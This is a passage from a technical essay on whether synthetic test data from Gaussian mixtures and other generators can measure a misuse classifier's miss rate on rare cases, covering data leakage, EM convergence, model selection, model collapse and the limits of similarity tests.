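I doubt that lost complexity explains all of the higher scores. The program fits the generator to the whole real data set before splitting it to train the forests. About half of the generated examples therefore derive from real examples that a given forest has already trained on, and many are exact copies. The share of exact copies was 84% for the horse-colic data, 79% for primary-tumor and 66% for breast-cancer (a different data set from the one above).

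A random forest usually classifies nearly all of its own training examples correctly. If all the generated examples were copies of real examples, half of them from the forest's training data, its accuracy on them would be about halfway between its accuracy on unseen real data and 100%. That would be 92% for horse-colic, 73% for primary-tumor and 85% for breast-cancer. The actual figures were 91%, 71% and 86%, so copying alone could account for the higher scores on these three datasets.

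Copying cannot account for every result. On SPECTF, a set of heart scans, the forest scored 81% on real data and 100% on generated data, where copying would predict about 91%. The generator probably made the classes too easy to separate, so a test on generated data would have shown no errors for a classifier that is wrong on 19% of real cases.

The same leak probably makes the results for training look better than they should, as it does in ROSE's holdout and bootstrap versions. A safety team would have this problem if it fitted a generator to the classifier's training data, but could avoid it by fitting the generator to real examples that the classifier has never seen.

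The generator's settings also affect the measured accuracy. The glass data set has only numerical features, so category encoding does not affect it, and the main difference between the two versions is the minimum spread of 0.05. The forest's accuracy on real data was 72% in both. On generated data it was 84% without the minimum spread and 63% with it. Some of that difference may be random variation, but this one smoothing constant in the generator appears to have moved the forest's measured accuracy from 12 points too high to 9 points too low.

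### Mixtures in outlier detection

Gaussian mixtures did better in a benchmark by Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*. An outlier detector looks for the few unusual examples in a data set without having any labels. Steinbuss and Böhm wanted test data with realistic ordinary examples and outliers of a known type. They fitted three models to the ordinary examples in 19 data sets:

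- a Gaussian mixture with up to nine components, using BIC to choose the number;
- a vine copula, which estimates each feature's distribution with a kernel density estimate and models the dependence between features pair by pair;
- a uniform distribution over the range of the data, as a crude comparison.

To check realism, they set aside 30% of the real data for testing. In the other 70%, they replaced the ordinary examples with generated ones, kept the real outliers, and trained a random forest to tell the two groups apart. They scored the forest on the test data using Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

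The mixture did best, with a median reduction in kappa close to zero when its examples replaced real ones in training. The vine copula did almost as well. This is good evidence that a mixture can reproduce the bulk of a numerical data set well enough for training. But the check is lenient, because even a forest trained on examples from the uniform distribution did better than guessing.

The second half of the benchmark is more informative about test sets. There, Steinbuss and Böhm generated the outliers too, without trying to imitate real ones, and used the results to compare detectors. For one type of outlier, they drew points from the fitted mixture with every covariance multiplied by five, so the points lie near a cluster but often outside it. For another, they scattered points uniformly over the whole space.

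The way the outliers were generated affected which detector scored best. On real data, the best were Isolation Forest, which isolates points by random splits, and a method based on distances to nearest neighbours. Uniform outliers gave a similar ranking, but every detector's average score was higher than on real data. With outliers from the widened mixture, the best detector was a version of the Local Outlier Factor that compares the density around a point with the density around only its five nearest neighbours. That version came last when the outliers were uniform.

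Steinbuss and Böhm conclude that the ranking of detectors for a given type of outlier is more meaningful than the absolute score, because the tester can raise or lower the score by changing the multiplier. The ranking is a reasonable basis for choosing between detectors, but a miss rate is an absolute score on the rare class, so it also depends on the multiplier.

### Fraud that spans several rows

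All the checks so far treat each row as a separate case. Fraud often shows up only across several rows, for example when a stolen card makes several purchases within minutes or many accounts share one device. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (Sajja, April 2026) measured whether generated data keep such patterns. It covers CTGAN, TVAE, a Gaussian copula and TabularARGN, which generates a row's features one after another. None of them is a Gaussian mixture or a kernel model.

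Sajja divides the distance between real and generated data by the distance between two random halves of the real data. A ratio of 1 means the generated data are as close to the real data as another real sample would be. The study uses 590,540 card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, to check card behaviour, which covers the timing of purchases, bursts and the triggering of simple fraud rules. It uses a separate data set of 151,112 online purchases to check shared devices.

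| Generator | Difference in column distributions | AUC, trained on generated and tested on real | Card behaviour (ratio) | Shared devices (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVAE | 0.294 | 0.806 | 24.4 | 89.3 |
| CTGAN | 0.257 | 0.798 | 32.2 | 99.7 |
| TabularARGN | 0.224 | 0.681 | 36.3 | 17.2 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.313 | 0.523 | 39.0 | 81.6 |

Lower is better in every column except the AUC, which was 0.903 for a classifier trained on real data.

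Sajja concludes that a generator's rank on the statistical and predictive checks doesn't predict how well it preserves fraud behaviour. CTGAN has the second-best AUC but the worst ratio for shared devices, while TabularARGN has the closest column distributions but comes third on card behaviour. I think the conclusion is too strong for the predictive check. The generators rank in the same order on card behaviour as on AUC, and the mismatch on shared devices comes from comparing an AUC on one data set with a ratio on another. With only four generators, neither pattern is strong evidence.

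The size of the ratios is better evidence. TVAE had an AUC of 0.806 and the best result for card behaviour, but its data were still 24 times as far from the real data as the two halves of the real data were from each other. A tester could not have seen this gap from the AUC alone.

The errors can also make a detector look worse than it is. One common rule flags a card used for more than three transactions in an hour. The share of fraudulent cards that trigger it was 36 percentage points lower in CTGAN's data than in the real data, so a test on the generated data would greatly understate how much fraud the rule catches.

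The main cause is that these generators produce each row independently. Sajja grouped the generated card transactions into cards afterwards, at random but with realistic group sizes, so there was no reason for one quick purchase to follow another. Gaussian mixtures and kernel models also draw each example independently, so they should have the same problem, although the study did not test them.

When Sajja let TVAE generate the class labels freely, it also produced too few fraudulent transactions, about 0.03% of the total instead of 3.5%. The results in the table come from a second run in which Sajja fixed the share of fraud in advance.

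### When a passed test becomes a proof

Patel, Garg and Cherukuri (2026), in *Generative AI for Encrypted Traffic Analysis*, generated 734,550 network traffic records from 367,275 real ones. Their generator combines the two simple approaches, drawing most records around cluster centres and making some of the normal traffic by adding a little noise to real records. It also exaggerates some anomalies to make the attacks more varied.

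Patel and colleagues conclude that the generated data preserve the real distributions because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave p-values above 0.05 for most features. But a p-value above 0.05 only means that the test did not detect a difference. Larger samples let the test detect smaller differences, and they do not give the sample size for this test. If they used all the records, even a gap of 0.3 percentage points between the real and generated cumulative distributions would have been significant. Passing would then be strong evidence that the distributions are close, but it would also be surprising, because they deliberately gave the generated data a larger share of anomalies. If they used 100 records from each side, a gap of 19 points could have passed. To support their claim, they would need to state the largest gap they would accept and show, at a stated confidence level, that the true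 gap is smaller.

Patel and colleagues' predictive check is also less reassuring than it looks. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, classified 93.1% of real records correctly after training on generated data, compared with 99.8% after training on real data. It did worse on anomalies than on normal traffic. The labels came from an algorithm set to mark 10% of the records as anomalous, so a classifier that labelled every record normal would have scored about 90%.

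## What happens to rare cases when the generator is fitted and sampled?

A generator can match most of a data set and still lose its rare cases at several points between the real data and the generated test set. This section follows the cluster of five misuse requests from the running example, which makes up 5% of misuse. The classifier misses all five.

### The sample may not contain the case

A kind of request that makes up 1 in 100,000 requests has about a 90% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000, since (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90. The company would need about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the sample contains none, no fitting method can recover it, because the sample would look the same if that kind of request did not exist.

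Many such kinds can add up, even if each one hardly matters by itself. Suppose misuse consists of 1,000 kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, so that the base rate is 1%. A sample of 10,000 requests then contains about 100 misuse requests, from about 95 kinds. The other 905 or so kinds account for about 90% of all misuse, and the generator is fitted without any examples of them. Real misuse is probably much less evenly spread than this, but a hundred examples can still leave out a lot of it.

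*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) sets the cutoff for rare cases at a probability of 1/M for a sample of size M, because below it the expected number of examples is less than one. The supplement compares a mixture of two Gaussians with a distribution that has similar peaks but fatter tails. With everything below 1/M removed, the two look the same, and so would the generators fitted to them.

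A sample can also contain too many or too few requests from a cluster. Among 100 misuse requests, an average of five come from the cluster, but there is a 12% chance of two or fewer. Even a generator that reproduced such a sample perfectly would give a miss rate of at most 4% instead of 6.9%. There is also a 6% chance of nine or more, which would raise the miss rate to at least 10.8%.

### Fitting may absorb a small component

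Expectation-maximisation, the standard algorithm for fitting a mixture, has particular trouble with small components. *Gaussian Mixture Model with Rare Events* (Li, Zhou and Wang, 2024) analyses a mixture of two components in which the rare one has weight α. It treats one round of the algorithm as a function that turns old estimates into new ones. How much of the error remains after each round depends on the largest eigenvalue of that function's derivative. If the eigenvalue is 0.5, the error eventually halves with every round, and if it is 1, the error stops shrinking.

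They prove that the derivative tends to a matrix with an eigenvalue of 1 as α tends to zero, even if the number of rare examples keeps growing. For the weight itself, this means that

error in α after a round ≈ error in α before it.

The error also affects the common component, whose estimated mean is off by about (m₀ − m₁) times the error in α, where m₀ is the common mean and m₁ is the rare one. The estimate of the rare component's mean barely improves, even if every other estimate is already right.

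A component's share of each example depends on its weight as well as its density. When the rare component's weight is tiny, the common component is assigned most of the share of examples that belong to the rare one. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, both components have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are 3 apart. With equal weights, the rare component gets 99% of an example that lies exactly at its centre. With a weight of 1% it gets 48%, and with a weight of 0.1% it gets only 8%, which is so little that the component hardly moves from one round of fitting to the next.

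Each simulation used 100,000 examples with a single feature, and Li and colleagues ran it 500 times:

| Weight of the rare component | Largest eigenvalue, no labels | Rounds, no labels | Largest eigenvalue, 10% labelled | Rounds, 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.932 | 120 | 0.839 | 54 |
| 10% | 0.953 | 177 | 0.858 | 63 |
| 1% | 0.984 | 436 | 0.885 | 75 |
| 0.1% | 0.9992 | 734 | 0.899 | 82 |

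A few hundred extra rounds take little computing time on data this simple, but the program may stop too early. At an eigenvalue of 0.9992, a hundred rounds remove only about 8% of the error, so a program limited to 100 rounds would return something close to its starting guess for the rare component. Halving the error takes about 870 rounds, so even some of the runs in the bottom row may have stopped before reaching the optimum. The typical error of the estimates was 0.27 in that row, compared with 0.009 with equal weights. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because only about 100 of the 100,000 examples are rare.

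Labelling some of the data restores convergence of the weight. If there are κ labelled examples for every unlabelled one, the eigenvalue for the weight falls from 1 to 1/(1 + κ). With 10% of the data labelled, κ is 1/9 and the formula gives 0.9, very close to the simulated 0.899. But Li and colleagues find numerically that the rare component's mean and covariance converge only if κ is large enough.

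They also tried the method on 1,970 road photographs. A pretrained neural network converted each photograph into 1,200 positions with 512 features each, and the task was to find the 0.225% of positions that contained a traffic sign. Without labels, the mixture reached an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Setting the threshold low enough to catch every sign in an image typically meant about 1,100 false alarms among its 1,200 positions. The AUC rose to 0.95 with labels for a quarter of the data and 0.97 with all the labels. Slow convergence may not fully explain the poor result without labels, since the most natural way to divide road scenes into two groups is probably not signs against everything else.

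### Labels help only with the groups they name

In the running example, the tester fits a separate mixture to the labelled misuse requests, so the rarity of misuse as a class causes no trouble for the algorithm. But no label separates the cluster's five requests from the other 95, so the cluster is a rare component within the misuse mixture. Its 5% weight is mild compared with those in the table above, but having only five examples is a more serious problem, because the theorem assumes that the number of rare examples grows without limit.

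*Preserving Clusters in Synthetic Data Sets Based on Correlations and Distributions* (2025) tests a generator that reproduces the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns. On a data set of textures with clearly separate clusters, the generator reproduced both but preserved none of the clusters. Fitting each class separately restored them, because every cluster in that data set is also a class with its own label. If two clusters had shared a label, fitting by class would presumably have merged them.

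### Model selection may reject the component

Suppose the tester fits the 100 misuse requests with one component and then with two, and uses BIC to choose between them. With full covariances, BIC selects two components only if the second raises the log-likelihood by at least about 152, as calculated earlier. If that gain has to come from the five requests in the cluster, each must contribute about 30, which means the two-component model must give each of them a density more than ten trillion times as high as the one-component model does.

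How distinct would the cluster have to be? If it has the same shape as the rest of misuse and does not overlap with it, the gain in log-likelihood is

(n/2) ln(1 + p(1 − p)D²) + n[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

where n is 100, p is 0.05 and D is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The second term is the cost of dividing the data between two components, about −20 here. Setting the gain equal to each score's threshold gives the smallest distance at which the cluster gets its own component:

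| Score | Full covariance | Diagonal covariance |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 10 standard deviations | 5 standard deviations |
| BIC | 25 standard deviations | 8 standard deviations |

(The diagonal column assumes that the cluster differs from the rest in one feature only.)

A cluster centred 10 standard deviations out on one feature would be obvious in a plot of that feature, but BIC with full covariances would still select a single component. That component has to cover both groups, so its mean moves to 0.5 and its standard deviation along that feature rises from 1 to 2.4. About 4.9% of real misuse lies beyond 8 standard deviations, but only 0.09% of generated misuse does, which would lower the measured miss rate to about 2.1%. About 14% of the generated requests land between 3 and 7 standard deviations, where there is almost no real misuse, so the real data can't show how the classifier should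 treat them.

This calculation gives the new component the same shape as the rest of misuse. If the program estimates the shape from the five requests instead, the score can err in the opposite direction. Five points vary in at most four directions around their mean, so their ten-by-ten covariance matrix has no variance in the other six. The matrix is therefore singular, and the density at the five points is infinite.

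In practice, whether the cluster gets a component can depend on the small constant that software adds to the variances for numerical stability. If the constant is a millionth of a feature's ordinary variance, each of the six flat directions adds 6.9 to the log-likelihood of each point, for a total of 41 per point, which is more than the 30 required by BIC. If it is one hundredth, the six directions add only 14. With the smaller constant, almost any five misuse requests would justify a component of their own, so BIC could also accept clusters that do not exist.

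A diagonal covariance usually avoids the infinite density, but each of its standard deviations still comes from only five values, so it is typically off by about a third.

### Some generators remove rare cases on purpose

The minimum number of examples per unit in Robnik-Šikonja's generator can have a large effect. Of the 845 units that the program built for 1,000 credit records, at least 690 must hold exactly one record. Raising the minimum from one to two would discard these and leave at most 155 units to supply the generated data.

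The program tends to create small units where an example lies far from others of its class or close to an opposing class. A classifier is more likely to make mistakes there, so a test set without examples from these areas will probably understate its error rate.

Robnik-Šikonja's program also rejects any draw outside the range of the real data, although new real requests can fall outside it. The program takes this range from the whole data set. With 10,000 requests, only about 0.2% of new ones will fall outside the range on at least one of the ten features, though the share will be higher for misuse if misuse tends to have extreme values. If the range came from only the 100 misuse requests and the features were independent, about 18% of new misuse requests would fall outside it.

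Privacy protection can have a similar effect. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (Yavo, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that works on the output of any generator. The filter gives each real record a radius equal to the distance to its nearest real neighbour, and marks a generated record unsafe if it falls within any of these radii. It then replaces the worst cases with new draws until the share of unsafe records drops below a threshold.

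The more isolated a real record is, the larger its radius. The filter first removes the generated records deepest inside a large radius, which are the neighbours of the most isolated real records. This makes sense for privacy, because unusual people are the easiest to identify, but it also removes the examples that a tester most needs when testing for rare misuse.

Yavo and colleagues also propose a repair for categories that are missing from the generated data. The program retrains part of a neural generator on the real rows in the missing category, then adds ten rows sampled from it to the generated data. If the category has fewer than ten real rows, the program adds random rows from the whole data set to reach ten, so a category with five real rows gets a training set that is half random rows. Together with the filter, the repair reduced the divergence between real and generated category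 distributions by up to 36%. But ten added rows may not match the category's true share, and the program checks only named categories, so it would not repair a missing unlabelled cluster.

### Gaussian tails are thin

A component can be in the right place and still produce too few extreme values. Suppose a feature really follows a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has heavy tails, and the generator describes it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The chance of a value this far above the mean is then:

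| Standard deviations above the mean | Student-t, three degrees of freedom | Gaussian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.69% | 0.13% | 5 |
| 4 | 0.31% | 0.003% | 100 |
| 6 | 0.095% | 0.0000001% | 1,000,000 |

About the same share of requests falls beyond two standard deviations in the real distribution and the Gaussian. Beyond six, a million real requests would include about 950, while the Gaussian would produce about one in a billion draws.

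More components can help, because a wide component with a small weight can approximate a heavy tail for some distance if the sample contains enough extreme values to fit it. Beyond that, the density again falls off as fast as a Gaussian's. A kernel density estimate with Gaussian kernels has the same problem, since it has almost no density more than a few bandwidths past the outermost real example.

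Neural generators have a similar weakness. Gu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Beyond the Norm*, a survey of synthetic data for rare events, report that they tend to produce typical examples from dense regions. Many of them also work by transforming Gaussian noise, which limits how extreme their output can be. A generator called HTGAN uses heavy-tailed noise instead. Others borrow from extreme value theory, which models the values above a high threshold u with a generalised Pareto distribution:

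P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, and a negative ξ means the values have an upper limit. In the Student-t example, ξ is 1/3.

This remedy works well if many values lie above the threshold. With k such values, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k. That is about 0.04 for the top tenth of 10,000 requests, but 0.42 for the top tenth of 100 misuse requests, which is too large to distinguish a heavy tail from one with an upper limit. The method also requires a quantity that can be extreme, such as rainfall or financial losses, and an unusual way of disguising a request may not be extreme on any scale.

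### Copies, and points unlike any real input

Rare cases can also appear in the synthetic data in a distorted form, for example as exact copies. Robnik-Šikonja's remedy for copies, the minimum spread of 0.05, works much better on some data than on others. It cut the share of copies from 40% to 3% for the DNA sequences in the promoters data and from 92% to 36% for a set of hearing disorders, but only from 92% to 84% for the horse-colic data.

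Copies can still be used as test cases. If the generator copies all 100 misuse requests equally often, the expected miss rate is the classifier's miss rate on those 100. But 10,000 copies contain no more information than the 100 originals, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be about ten times too narrow.

A wide bandwidth places generated points too far from the real ones. Suppose the cluster's spread in each feature is 0.3 times that of misuse as a whole. The kernel generator picks one of the cluster's requests 5% of the time, as it should, and then adds noise with a bandwidth of 0.67, which Silverman's rule gives for ten features. Only about 2% of the points generated from the cluster's requests land in the region that holds 95% of real cluster requests. With a single feature, the figure would be about 75%.

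If the classifier's blind spot is no larger than that region, the measured miss rate is again about 2.1%. The generator samples the cluster in the right proportion, but the noise then moves nearly all of those points out of it.

Adding independent noise to each feature also breaks the relations between features. If the features include word count and character count, some generated requests will have more words than characters. The tester learns nothing about real requests from a miss on such a point.

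### Generating more misuse does not restore what the fit lost

The tester can set the class shares, and so can generate more misuse. This provides enough misuse examples to count and reduces the random error in the measured miss rate, but it doesn't change the fitted density of misuse. If the generator places 0.1% of misuse in the cluster, 10,000 generated misuse requests contain about ten from the cluster, and a million contain about 1,000. The expected miss rate is 2.1% in both cases.

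Gu and colleagues include importance sampling among the methods for generating extremes. It draws extra examples from the tail, which the tester can then give less weight when computing the miss rate. The resulting estimate is very precise for the fitted model, but it includes any errors the model has in the tail.

To raise the share of the cluster itself, someone has to notice it and label its five requests. The tester can then fit a separate model to those five, so that the other 95 don't affect the fit, and choose the cluster's share directly. With five requests out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the cluster's true share runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, which corresponds to miss rates between 3.6% and 13%. All the generated cluster requests will still be variations on the same five examples.

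### Refitting a generator to its own output

The losses compound if someone fits a new generator to the output of an old one. A safety team could do this by accident if it added generated requests to its labelled data and fitted the next generator to the combined pool. Shumailov and colleagues call the result *model collapse*. The model first loses the tails of the original distribution, and later converges on a distribution that looks little like the original and often has a much smaller variance.

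Chance alone can cause this. Suppose each round draws 100 misuse requests and the next generator reproduces their proportions perfectly. The number of requests from the cluster then changes at random from round to round, but once it reaches zero it stays there. If the cluster starts with five requests, it has disappeared in about 20% of runs after five rounds and in about 40% after ten. Its average share across all runs stays at 5%, because it tends to grow in the runs where it survives.

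The spread of a component also drifts. Shumailov and colleagues prove that when a Gaussian is repeatedly refitted to a fixed number of its own samples, its variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens even though each round's variance estimate is unbiased. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the product of many such factors typically shrinks towards zero. The variance typically falls by about 1% per round with 100 examples and by about a quarter with five, so a small component collapses much sooner than a large one. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds signs of the same collapse in a mixture of two equally weighted Gaussians refitted to 1,000 of its own samples in each round.

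Language models show a related effect. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on text generated by its predecessor. The model fine-tuned on real text had a mean perplexity of 34, where lower is better, and training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. Later models produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some that the original would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

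Later work gives more reason to expect that complete collapse can be avoided, but not that rare cases will survive. Several studies, including *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), examine what happens when real and generated data accumulate instead of replacing each other. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) summarises their finding as showing that accumulation prevents complete collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) agrees that enough human data can prevent it, but reports that small, fixed shares are not enough and that more is needed than earlier work implied. This is hard to reconcile with the mild loss that Shumailov and colleagues saw with 10%. However, their experiment was short, and perplexity is an average, so it can stay low while rare cases disappear.

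*ForTIFAI* (2025) tries a different remedy on Gaussian mixtures. Ordinary mixtures collapsed quickly when refitted to their own output, but discarding the most probable fifth of the samples in each round preserved their structure for noticeably longer. The drawback for a generated test set is that discarding those samples raises the share of everything else by a quarter, so a cluster with 5% of misuse would have 6.25% after one round.

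Zhang and colleagues also show that a rare group can keep its share of the samples while losing many of its most typical members. They repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and its own output, with bags as the rare category and random noise added to some of the generated examples. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed other items into the bag category and moved real bags away from its centre. A category's total share can hold steady in this way because the items it gains offset those it loses, even as fewer remain near the centre. A kernel generator adds noise to every example it produces, so this can begin in the first round.

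## Does passing a similarity check show that the rare cases are right?

Suppose the generator in the running example loses the cluster of five requests, spreads its weight over the other misuse, and gets everything else exactly right. Then 0.05% of real requests fall in a region where no generated requests do. No event's probability differs by more than that between the two distributions, so their total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event) is 0.0005. The reported miss rate still falls from 6.9% to 2%.

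A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated requests rejects at the 5% level if it finds a gap of about 0.019 or more. Here the true gap is at most 0.0005 on any feature, and chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.012. Lowering the threshold to 0.0005 would take about 15 million requests in each set, and a real set that large would contain about 7,500 requests from the cluster.

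A classifier trained to tell real from generated data, a discriminator, does no better. As Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, set out, its accuracy on real data plus its accuracy on generated data, minus one, cannot exceed the total variation distance, and the best possible discriminator reaches that limit. On an even mix of the two, the best accuracy is therefore

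(1 + 0.0005) / 2 = 50.025%.

With 20,000 requests, that means 10,005 right answers, compared with 10,000 from guessing. The standard error of the accuracy is about 0.35 percentage points, 14 times the difference the tester is looking for.

### Looking in the right place

A discriminator's accuracy is a poor check on rare cases because it counts every request equally. Michel and Näf give an example with twelve features. One distribution is a standard normal, and the other is the same except that 1% of its points come from a cluster shifted by three standard deviations on two features. They drew 10,000 points from each and used a random forest to estimate the probability that each point came from the second distribution. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the forest flagged 4,879 points from the first distribution and 4,850 from the second (p = 0.65). With a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 13 points from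 the first and 75 from the second (p = 0.0009).

So a tester should look at the points a discriminator is most confident about as well as its overall score. This helps less in the running example, where the cluster is 20 times rarer. At the same detection rates, five cluster requests would add about three flags to a background of 13. The real detection rates would probably be worse, since the forest would have far fewer cluster points to learn from.

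A tester who already knows where the cluster lies can detect its loss much more easily. *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction* (2018) states that about 1/δ samples are "necessary and sufficient" to tell apart two distributions at total variation distance δ if one never produces some event and the other produces it with probability δ. If the event has a probability near one half under both, the number is about 1/δ². With δ at 0.0005, these are 2,000 and 4 million samples. The missing cluster is the first case, and 10,000 real requests contain evidence of its loss, because five of them lie in a region with no generated ones. If the two sources were equally likely to produce requests there, all five would be real only one time in 32. But a tester can do that calculation only after someone has picked out the region, and a search through thousands of possible regions would turn up many with five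 real requests and no generated ones by chance.

### How far a small difference can move a miss rate

The running example is one case of a general bound. Let P be the real distribution, Q the generated one and d their total variation distance. Take any group of harmful inputs that has probability s in the real data and that the generator produces at least sometimes. Write M for the event that an input belongs to the group and the classifier misses it, and C for the event that it belongs to the group and the classifier catches it. If the group's miss rate is a on real data and b on generated data, then P(M) = as and P(C) = (1 − a)s, so

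(1 − b)P(M) − bP(C) = (a − b)s.

With Q in place of P, the left side is zero, because b is the miss rate under Q. Subtracting one from the other gives

(a − b)s = (1 − b)[P(M) − Q(M)] − b[P(C) − Q(C)].

Neither bracket can be larger than d in size, and the weights 1 − b and b add up to one. Therefore

|a − b| ≤ d / s.

A generator reaches this limit if it moves a probability of d from missed members of the group to caught ones. For misuse as a whole, s is 0.01 and d is 0.0005, so the miss rate can be off by up to 5 percentage points, and the actual error of 4.9 points is close to that. For a group as rare as the cluster, s equals d at 0.0005, so the limit is 100 points and doesn't restrict the error.

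To promise that the miss rate on misuse is right to within one percentage point, the company would have to show that d is at most one hundredth of the base rate:

| Base rate | Largest acceptable d | Best discriminator's accuracy at that d | Examples per side at which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold equals d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 | 50.05% | 3.7 million |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 50.005% | 370 million |
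| 0.05% | 0.000005 | 50.00025% | 150 billion |

Actual generators produce much larger distances than these. Many features of Robnik-Šikonja's generated data failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With at most 1,000 examples in each sample, a feature fails only if the measured gap is 0.06 or more. If d is 0.06 and the base rate is 1%, the bound allows any miss rate from 0 to 100%.

This example may be a worst case. If the generator had lost five misuse requests at random, the expected miss rate would not have changed, because those five would on average be no harder for the classifier than the rest. But the generator and the classifier probably tend to make errors on the same kinds of requests, since a cluster with few examples is hard to fit and also hard for a classifier trained on similar data to learn. In the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, the hip fractures that the classifier missed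 most often also belonged to small groups. The overlap here is inferred, not measured, and its size will differ from one classifier to another.

### Why nobody can show that the distance is small

To show that two distributions are close, the tester needs an upper confidence bound on d, a number that d exceeds at most 5% of the time. Hore and Barber prove in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) that for continuous data, no useful bound exists without assumptions about the distributions. Any valid 95% bound must equal 1, the largest possible distance, at least 95% of the time. This is true for any sample size, even if the data have a single feature and the two distributions are identical.

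Suppose we replace the real distribution with an enormous but finite list of points drawn from it, and the generated distribution with another such list. Samples of 10,000 from the lists would look just like samples from the originals, but the lists share no points, so the total variation distance between them is 1. Since we cannot rule this out from the samples, a bound that is valid for every pair of distributions has to allow for a distance of 1.

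Sorting the data into categories makes it possible to estimate the distance, but this can still take many examples. Hore and Barber cite results showing that with K categories, a consistent estimate needs many more than K/log K examples. Ten features with ten levels each make ten billion categories, so K/log K is about 430 million.

A lower bound, by contrast, is easy to get, because if any event's probability differs between the two sets, the distance is at least that difference. Michel and Näf's method uses a discriminator to find such bounds and chooses the cutoff from the data. In their example with the 1% cluster, the bound is zero at a cutoff of 0.5 and positive at the cutoff chosen from the data. A positive lower bound shows that the generator is wrong somewhere, but a bound of zero is compatible with any distance.

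Hore and Barber propose a substitute that a tester can bound from above. They add the same random noise to both distributions and then take the total variation distance, which they call the *blurred* distance. Their basic 95% bound is the blurred distance between the two samples plus

√( (ln 20 / 2) · (1/n + 1/m) ),

where n and m are the sample sizes. With 10,000 on each side, this margin is 0.017, or 35 times the whole effect of losing the cluster. Getting it down to 0.0001 would take about 300 million examples on each side. They also give a version whose margin shrinks as the noise grows, but more noise also hides more of the differences between the distributions, and the blurred distance is never larger than the original one.

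A small blurred distance would limit the error in the miss rate only for a classifier whose inputs carry the same noise. If the noise is wide enough to move requests from the cluster into ordinary misuse, the blurred distance will be small even if the generator has lost the cluster. When the number of features is well above the logarithm of the sample size (about 9 for 10,000 examples), almost every noise level is either too low to give a useful bound or so high that everything looks alike. Hore and Barber show that this depends on the effective number of dimensions, so the problem is less severe for data close to a low-dimensional plane.

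### Checking the misuse class by itself

The company has labels, so it should compare real misuse with generated misuse, without mixing in harmless requests. The distance is then 0.05 instead of 0.0005, and it limits the error in the miss rate directly, since every input in the comparison is misuse.

However, checking only the misuse requests also shrinks the sample. With 100 requests on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect only gaps of about 0.19 or more. Generating unlimited requests lowers that threshold only to 0.14, because the 100 real ones then cause nearly all the uncertainty. With about 740 real misuse requests, the threshold would fall to 0.05, but the test would still have only a roughly even chance of detecting the loss, and only if the cluster lies at the very end of some feature's range. The company could instead run the classifier on those 740 requests and measure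 the miss rate with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, without any generator.

Similarly, the blurred distance has a margin of 0.12 with 100 real misuse requests and unlimited generated ones, so even the best possible result would not rule out an error of 12 percentage points. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 15,000 real misuse requests.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also weak in the tails. Gu and colleagues recommend it for extreme data because it responds to differences in both location and shape, but Moscovich Eiger, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013), in *The Calibrated Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*, write that it "lacks power at the tails". The test applies one threshold to the whole distribution, and the threshold must be high enough to allow for the middle, where the measured shares vary most by chance. Suppose a generator never produces the top 1% of a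 feature's values and replaces them with ordinary ones. Among 10,000 real requests, about 100 lie beyond anything in the generated data. The gap between the two cumulative distributions is only 0.01, so the generator will usually pass the test.

In *TailBooster*, Aly, Sharpanskykh and Hoekstra (2026) trained the neural generator TVAE on records of US domestic flights. The distributions of individual features in its output were on average 86% similar to those in the real data, which they consider high. Yet the generated arrival delays stayed well below the longest real delays, which run to several hundred minutes.

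Aly and colleagues then trained separate generators on the extreme air times and the extreme delays, added their output, and removed implausible records. They measured the effect with a discriminator score that averages accuracy with a related measure, where about 0.5 means guessing. The score improved from 0.88 to 0.78 for the whole data set, from 0.92 to 0.54 for flights with extreme air times, and from 0.88 to 0.58 for those with extreme delays. A large improvement in the tails thus made only a modest difference to the overall score. (The discriminator had already recognised the original synthetic data as generated, so this generator did not pass every check.) They could score the extreme flights separately because such flights are easy to define and they had plenty of them. The two extra generators alone supplied more than 8,000 records.

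Coverage measures are also more informative when computed separately for each group. *Context-Conditioned Generative Models Enable Subnational Refinement of Sparse Humanitarian Surveys* (2026) uses recall because it responds to gaps in the generated data, and prepares the comparison region by region. In the running example, losing the cluster lowers recall by 0.05 percentage points over all requests but by 5 points within misuse. A list of the uncovered requests would be more useful than the percentage, because a reader may notice if, for example, five of them are disguised in the same way.

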